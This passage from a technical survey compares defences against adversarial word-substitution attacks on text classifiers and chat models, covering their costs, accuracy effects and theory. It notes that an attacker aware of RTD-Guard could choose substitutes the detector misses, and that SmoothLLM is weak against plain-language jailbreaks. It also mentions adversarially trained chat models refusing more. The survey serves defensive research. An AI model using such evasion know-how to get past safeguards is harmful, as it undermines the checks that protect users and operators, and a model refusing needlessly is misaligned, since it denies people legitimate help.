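Some methods try to avoid these costs by leaving all or most of the classifier unchanged. *SHIELD* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) replaces only the last layer. *Don’t Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) puts a second model, ATINTER, in front of the classifier to rewrite each text. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a ready-made model to detect altered texts.

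### Requirements compared

The accuracy column gives the lowest and highest changes in clean accuracy, in percentage points, across published tests. The tests used different models and datasets, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | Needs weights? | What to retrain | Limits on the model | Extra training compute | Passes per query | Clean accuracy | To redo for a new model or task |
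|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (altered text) | Yes | Whole classifier | Needs gradients | About 6.7 hours of attacks per epoch for 20,000 reviews | 1 | −3.4 to +0.5 | Attacks and training |
| FreeLB++ (embeddings) | Yes | Whole classifier | None | 10 to 30 forward and backward passes per update | 1 | +0.6 to +1.1 | Training |
| CAT (chat models) | Yes | Model or adapter | None | 6 h 40 min on two A100s for 7 billion weights | 1 | Exam scores steady, more refusals | Training |
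| SEM (synonym encoding) | To retrain | Whole classifier | None | Almost none | 1 | −2.9 to −0.5 | Training, and the table for a new vocabulary |
| RanMASK | To retrain | Whole classifier | None | Little | 16 to 100 | −4.8 to +1.5 | Masking rate and training |
| SAFER | To retrain | Top layer of BERT | None | Little | 16 to 100, or 5,000 for a certificate | −5.5 to +1.3 | Training |
| Sample Shielding | No | Nothing | None | None | 100 | −42.1 to +0.2 | Sampling rate |
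| SmoothLLM (chat models) | No | Nothing | None | None | 2 to 20 | −6.4 to −5.5 | Share of characters to change |
| IBP | Yes | Whole classifier | A rule for every operation, no usable result on BERT | 2 to 4 times as long per epoch | 1, or 2 for a certificate | −10.1 to −1.9 | Rules and training |
| SHIELD | Yes | Last layer | None | Trains 8% as many weights | 1 | −4.0 to about level | New last layer |
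| ATINTER | No | A separate rewriter | None | Attacks on the whole training set, then five epochs | 1, plus the rewriter | −0.5 to +0.1 | Often nothing for a new model, a new rewriter for a distant task |
| RTD-Guard | No | Nothing | Must return scores | None | 2, plus a detector | Depends on what happens to flagged texts | Threshold, and the detector for a new language |

The defences also differ in what the developer must know about the attacker. Li and colleagues point out that training on attacked texts requires the developer to choose an attack in advance. SEM, SAFER and IBP depend on a synonym list, while FreeLB++ and RanMASK need no knowledge of the attacker.

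### Why input randomisation still involves training

Researchers often say that input randomisation requires no retraining. *SAFER* presents its method as working with any pre-trained model and needing only the model's answers. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly uses randomised smoothing because it does not depend on a model's design and so suits large models.

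The guarantee holds for any classifier, as described. But a classifier trained only on ordinary text may mislabel many of the altered copies, leaving the top label with too small a lead to certify. *SAFER* therefore trains its classifier on randomly altered text, and RanMASK trains on masked text for the same reason. With BERT, *SAFER* updates only the top layer, which takes less computation than full fine-tuning but still requires access to the weights.

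Sample Shielding needs no extra training, but its effect on accuracy depends heavily on the task. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, it lowered BERT's clean accuracy on news from 94.9% to 90.8%. On MNLI's sentence pairs, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 41.4%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

### When extra training is cheaper than extra copies

Adversarial training adds computation once, during training, while input randomisation adds it to every query. The number of queries at which the totals match depends on the settings. Li and colleagues used 30 gradient steps for FreeLB++ on news and 100 copies per text for RanMASK. If the training set has 120,000 texts, training lasts three epochs, and a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, the totals match at about 320,000 queries.

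1. Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per text, equal to 3 forward passes.
2. With 30 steps, each text takes 30 × 3 = 90, which is 87 more.
3. Over three epochs, the extra computation is 120,000 × 3 × 87, or about 31 million forward passes.
4. Classifying 100 copies instead of one adds 99 passes to every query.
5. The totals match after 31.3 million / 99, or about 316,000 queries.

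A service with 10,000 queries a day would reach that number in about a month. After that, randomisation uses more compute in total. RanMASK's training does not affect the comparison because training on masked text takes about as long as ordinary training.

The break-even point varies widely with the settings. For film reviews, Li and colleagues used ten steps and 16 copies, which with 25,000 training reviews puts it at about 135,000 queries. Certifying every answer with SAFER's 5,000 copies reaches the same 31 million passes after 6,300 texts. Sample Shielding keeps 30% of the words in each copy, so if computation is proportional to length, its 100 copies require about as much computation as 30 full texts, and the break-even point rises to about 1.1 million queries.

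Developers also rarely train only once. A developer who tries five settings with 30 steps each needs about 1.6 million queries to offset the computation used in training, and one who retrains every month has to repeat that computation each time. A model can process copies of a text in parallel, so randomisation may slow each answer much less than it increases total computation.

The calculation assumes that the two defences protect equally well. In Li and colleagues' tests on news, however, FreeLB++ protected better against TextFooler, and RanMASK against BERT-Attack. Choosing between them by cost is therefore reasonable only if the developer has no particular attack in mind.

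### SHIELD: replacing only the last layer

A greedy attack compares the scores of many versions of a text and assumes that the same model produced all of them. SHIELD breaks this assumption. It replaces the classifier's last layer with five small networks, called heads, and combines their scores as

(1/5) · Σ αⱼ wⱼ yⱼ,

where yⱼ is the scores from head j, wⱼ is a weight that depends on the text, and αⱼ is a partly random number between 0 and 1. Training encourages the heads to rely on different words.

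Suppose an edit lowers the positive score from 0.9 to 0.8 on one head and from 0.7 to 0.6 on another. If SHIELD relies mostly on the second head for the original text and on the first head for the edited text, the attacker sees the score rise from 0.7 to 0.8 and discards a useful edit.

SHIELD adds 8.3% to BERT's parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In tests on short film reviews, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 8% to 26% and barely changed its accuracy on clean text. On clickbait headlines, accuracy rose from 44% to 92%. Le and colleagues tested 14 published attacks, none of them designed to defeat SHIELD.

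Gupta and colleagues found much less benefit. On the same collection of short reviews, the share of attacked texts that survived TextFooler rose only from 10.7% to 12.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.1%. The difference may come from the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly SHIELD favours a single head. Le and colleagues chose the temperature that best defended against two attacks, including TextFooler, while Gupta and colleagues chose the one that best preserved clean accuracy. Gupta and colleagues describe SHIELD as very sensitive to this setting, so the larger gains may depend on tuning it. Some of those gains probably also come from confusing the attacker's search rather than removing adversarial examples.

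### ATINTER: rewriting the input

ATINTER tries to turn an attacked text back into the original before it reaches the classifier. It is a 220-million-weight version of T5, a language model that turns one text into another.

Gupta and colleagues built the training data by running TextFooler on every training text and keeping each intermediate version. In one example, the attack changed "thin" to "lean" in a negative film review and then "boils" to "boiled", which flipped the label. ATINTER is trained to turn both altered versions back into the original. It is also trained to copy unaltered texts exactly, which is why it has little effect on clean accuracy.

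The table compares it with earlier defences on BERT. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the share of attacked texts that survived TextFooler with no limit on queries.

| Defence | SST-2 | Short film reviews | MNLI | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% / 4.8% | 84.2% / 10.7% | 83.5% / 1.1% | 94.9% / 18.2% |
| Adversarial training | 88.4% / 5.7% | 84.2% / 11.3% | 80.8% / 2.7% | 94.1% / 19.1% |
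| SHIELD | 88.8% / 6.6% | 82.1% / 12.1% | 79.5% / 2.9% | 92.4% / 20.1% |
| SAFER | 89.3% / 8.7% | 85.5% / 3.7% | 78.0% / 1.7% | 91.2% / 15.7% |
| Sample Shielding | 76.8% / 6.6% | 76.2% / 12.1% | 41.4% / 17.5% | 90.8% / 52.6% |
| ADFAR | 89.9% / 19.5% | 82.4% / 17.5% | 78.1% / 10.5% | 92.4% / 58.3% |
| ATINTER | 92.0% / 24.0% | 84.3% / 21.1% | 83.0% / 16.1% | 94.7% / 73.0% |

ATINTER has the best balance on every dataset, but its protection is strong only on news. On SST-2, TextFooler fooled the classifier on 76% of the texts it attempted, so accuracy under attack was about 22%. The comparison favours ATINTER and ADFAR because both train on examples generated by TextFooler.

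ATINTER raised average survival across TextFooler and four other attacks from 20.4% to 29.4% on SST-2 and from 46.6% to 67.6% on news. It helped against DeepWordBug's typos, although it was trained only on word substitutions. It hardly helped against BAE on SST-2, where survival rose from 33.9% to 34.2%.

A larger rewriter works better. On SST-2, average survival was 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter and 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one, which is more than 25 times the size of the BERT classifier it protects.

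#### Using the same rewriter elsewhere

A developer can put the rewriter in front of a different classifier without training either model again. Gupta and colleagues trained ATINTER on attacks against BERT and used it with three other classifiers on SST-2. Survival under TextFooler rose from 5.0% to 25.1% for RoBERTa, from 2.9% to 17.8% for DistilBERT, and from 4.2% to 19.0% for ALBERT. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for each classifier.

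The SST-2 rewriter also worked on the short film reviews. Survival was 29.3%, compared with 21.1% for a rewriter trained on those reviews, probably because SST-2 has about six times as many training texts. On news, survival rose from 18.2% to 30.8%, less than a quarter of the gain from a rewriter trained on news. On MNLI, survival reached only 2.8%.

#### What rewriting costs

A query took 22 milliseconds with SHIELD, which adds little to the time of an ordinary classifier, and 95 with ATINTER. ATINTER's delay would matter in a busy service, but some randomised defences are slower. SAFER was the slowest method in the comparison, and Gupta and colleagues reduced its candidate synonyms per word from 100 to 30 because the original setting was impractical to run.

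ATINTER doesn't require retraining the classifier, but training its rewriter takes a lot of computation. TextFooler queried undefended BERT an average of 334 times per news item. At that rate, attacking 120,000 training texts takes about 40 million forward passes, more than the extra 31 million for FreeLB++ in the break-even example. Training T5 for five epochs adds to that total. ATINTER saves computation only if the developer reuses the rewriter for several classifiers.

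The attacks in these tests searched against the rewriter and classifier together, but none tried to exploit the rewriter itself. Gupta and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because an attacker sees only the classifier's scores, and they advise developers to check before relying on it.

### RTD-Guard: detecting altered texts

RTD-Guard needs no examples of attacked text and no training. It uses ELECTRA, a language model whose pre-training included predicting which words in a sentence another model had replaced. An attacker's substitutes often resemble those replacements.

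1. ELECTRA estimates, for each token, the probability that it is a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. The classifier labels both the original text and the masked one.
4. RTD-Guard squares the change in the score of the original answer, and flags the text if the result is above 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3.

In one example, an attack made BERT label a report about an Olympic cyclist as science and technology, with a score of 0.63. After masking, BERT gave sport a score of 0.98, so science and technology scored at most 0.02. The squared change in the science and technology score is at least 0.61², or 0.37, well above the threshold.

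Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on three datasets with four attacks each. With the threshold set so that 10% of unaltered texts were falsely flagged, it caught 96.3% to 100% of the altered ones. It was the best of seven detectors in 11 of the 12 combinations. Masking by gradients works less well because the words with the largest gradients in an unaltered text are often the ones that carry its meaning, so masking them changes the score and causes false alarms.

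Checking 2,444 news items took 35.3 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds for classification alone. A detector that deletes every word in turn took 384.1 seconds.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is still high for most services. If ten of 10,000 messages are attacks, RTD-Guard would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 1,000 ordinary messages. A developer could not block every flagged message, and would do better to send them to a slower defence, much as ADFAR randomises only suspicious texts, or to raise the threshold and miss more attacks.

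The altered texts came from attacks on BERT alone, so the attacker never had to get past the detector. An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could run ELECTRA too and choose only substitutes that it does not flag. Zhu and colleagues did not test this. The method also needs a suitable detector for each language.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some tasks no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. In its example, each input has one feature that matches the correct label 95% of the time and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with the label. A classifier that averages enough weak features is right more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can shift each of them slightly so that their average indicates the wrong label.

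The proof compares two situations that look the same to the classifier.

- In 5% of unaltered inputs, the reliable feature is wrong and the weak features are right. A very accurate classifier has to follow the weak features here.
- In 95% of attacked inputs, the reliable feature is right and the weak features, after the attack, are wrong. A robust classifier has to follow the reliable feature here.

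Suppose the classifier is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs. Even if all its errors fall among the 5% of inputs with a misleading reliable feature, it follows that feature in at most a fifth of such cases. Under attack it is therefore right on at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, a classifier with error δ on clean inputs has an accuracy under attack of at most

δ · p / (1 − p),

where p is how often the reliable feature is right. Using only that feature gives 95% accuracy both with and without an attack.

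More data does not help, because the conflict is part of the task. Ordinary tasks may not be like this. If substitutions preserve meaning, a careful reader is both accurate and robust, so a classifier that is both must be possible. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) make a similar argument for images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They show that images of different classes in standard collections are far enough apart for one classifier to be accurate and robust, and blame the loss of accuracy on current training methods. Nakkiran (2019) offers another explanation in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. He constructs tasks in which simple classifiers have to trade accuracy for robustness, although more complex ones may not have to.

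The argument about separation applies to text only if the synonym lists are good. With a poor list, substitutions can turn a positive review and a negative review into the same text, which no classifier can label correctly for both.

#### How correct extra examples can do harm

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that training on altered examples can lower accuracy even when a perfect solution exists and every altered example has the right label. They study linear regression, in which a model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. When several sets of weights fit the training data, training selects the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

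Suppose the true weights of two features are 1 and 0, and the original training data contain no information about either. The model sets both to 0, so its errors are 1 and 0. An extra example correctly shows that the two weights add to 1. The model now chooses the smallest weights that fit, 0.5 and 0.5, so both are wrong by 0.5. If the second feature counts ten times as much in the test data, the total squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75.

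With enough data the model would learn both weights, so this loss should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues saw this happen on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They also tested robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels unlabelled data and a second model trains on it adversarially. Compared with adversarial training alone, using 500,000 extra images this way raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training had 95.2% clean accuracy. They prove that the method removes the loss in linear regression. They did not test it on text, but it would be worth trying because unlabelled text is easy to collect.

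#### What happens with text

Defences that remove information from the input usually lower accuracy. Merging synonyms, as SEM does, lowers it by up to about three points. *MaskPure* reports that when RanMASK's masking rate on news rose from 40% to 90%, the median number of changed words covered by its guarantee rose from one to five, but clean accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.1%.

Training on perturbed embeddings is the main exception, since FreeLB++ improved accuracy both with and without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can also improve image classifiers when training data are scarce. Scarcity alone does not convincingly explain FreeLB++'s gains, since it still gained 0.6 points on news with a large training set. BERT's pre-training may contribute more to these gains.

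Even FreeLB++ shows a trade-off with enough gradient steps, because it needs more of them for the most robustness than for the best clean accuracy. The theory still allows both to improve, and the text results show that they can at moderate settings. Accuracy is likely to fall only when the defence hides words that the task needs or trains on alterations that are too large.

### Choosing a defence

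FreeLB++ is a good first choice for a developer who has the weights of a text classifier with heavy traffic. It needs no synonym list, adds no computation per query and tends to improve accuracy on clean inputs. SEM is a reasonable substitute when the training budget is very small and the likely attacks are word swaps from a known list, but not when fine distinctions between words matter.

Randomisation is better suited to a classifier that receives few queries or belongs to another company. Sample Shielding needs only labels, but it is suitable only for long texts with many clues to the answer. If the service returns scores, RTD-Guard is a first check that takes little compute. ATINTER makes sense for a team that runs several classifiers on similar text and has the compute for one large round of attacks.

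Anyone who needs a guarantee has fewer options. SAFER is the practical choice for BERT if certificates are needed only occasionally, and IBP is the practical choice for a small network that has to certify many texts quickly.

For a chat model, adversarial training is the strongest option for developers who have the weights, as long as they also test for needless refusals. SmoothLLM can block machine-generated suffixes on a model behind an API, but it is weaker against jailbreaks in plain language, so it should not be the only defence.
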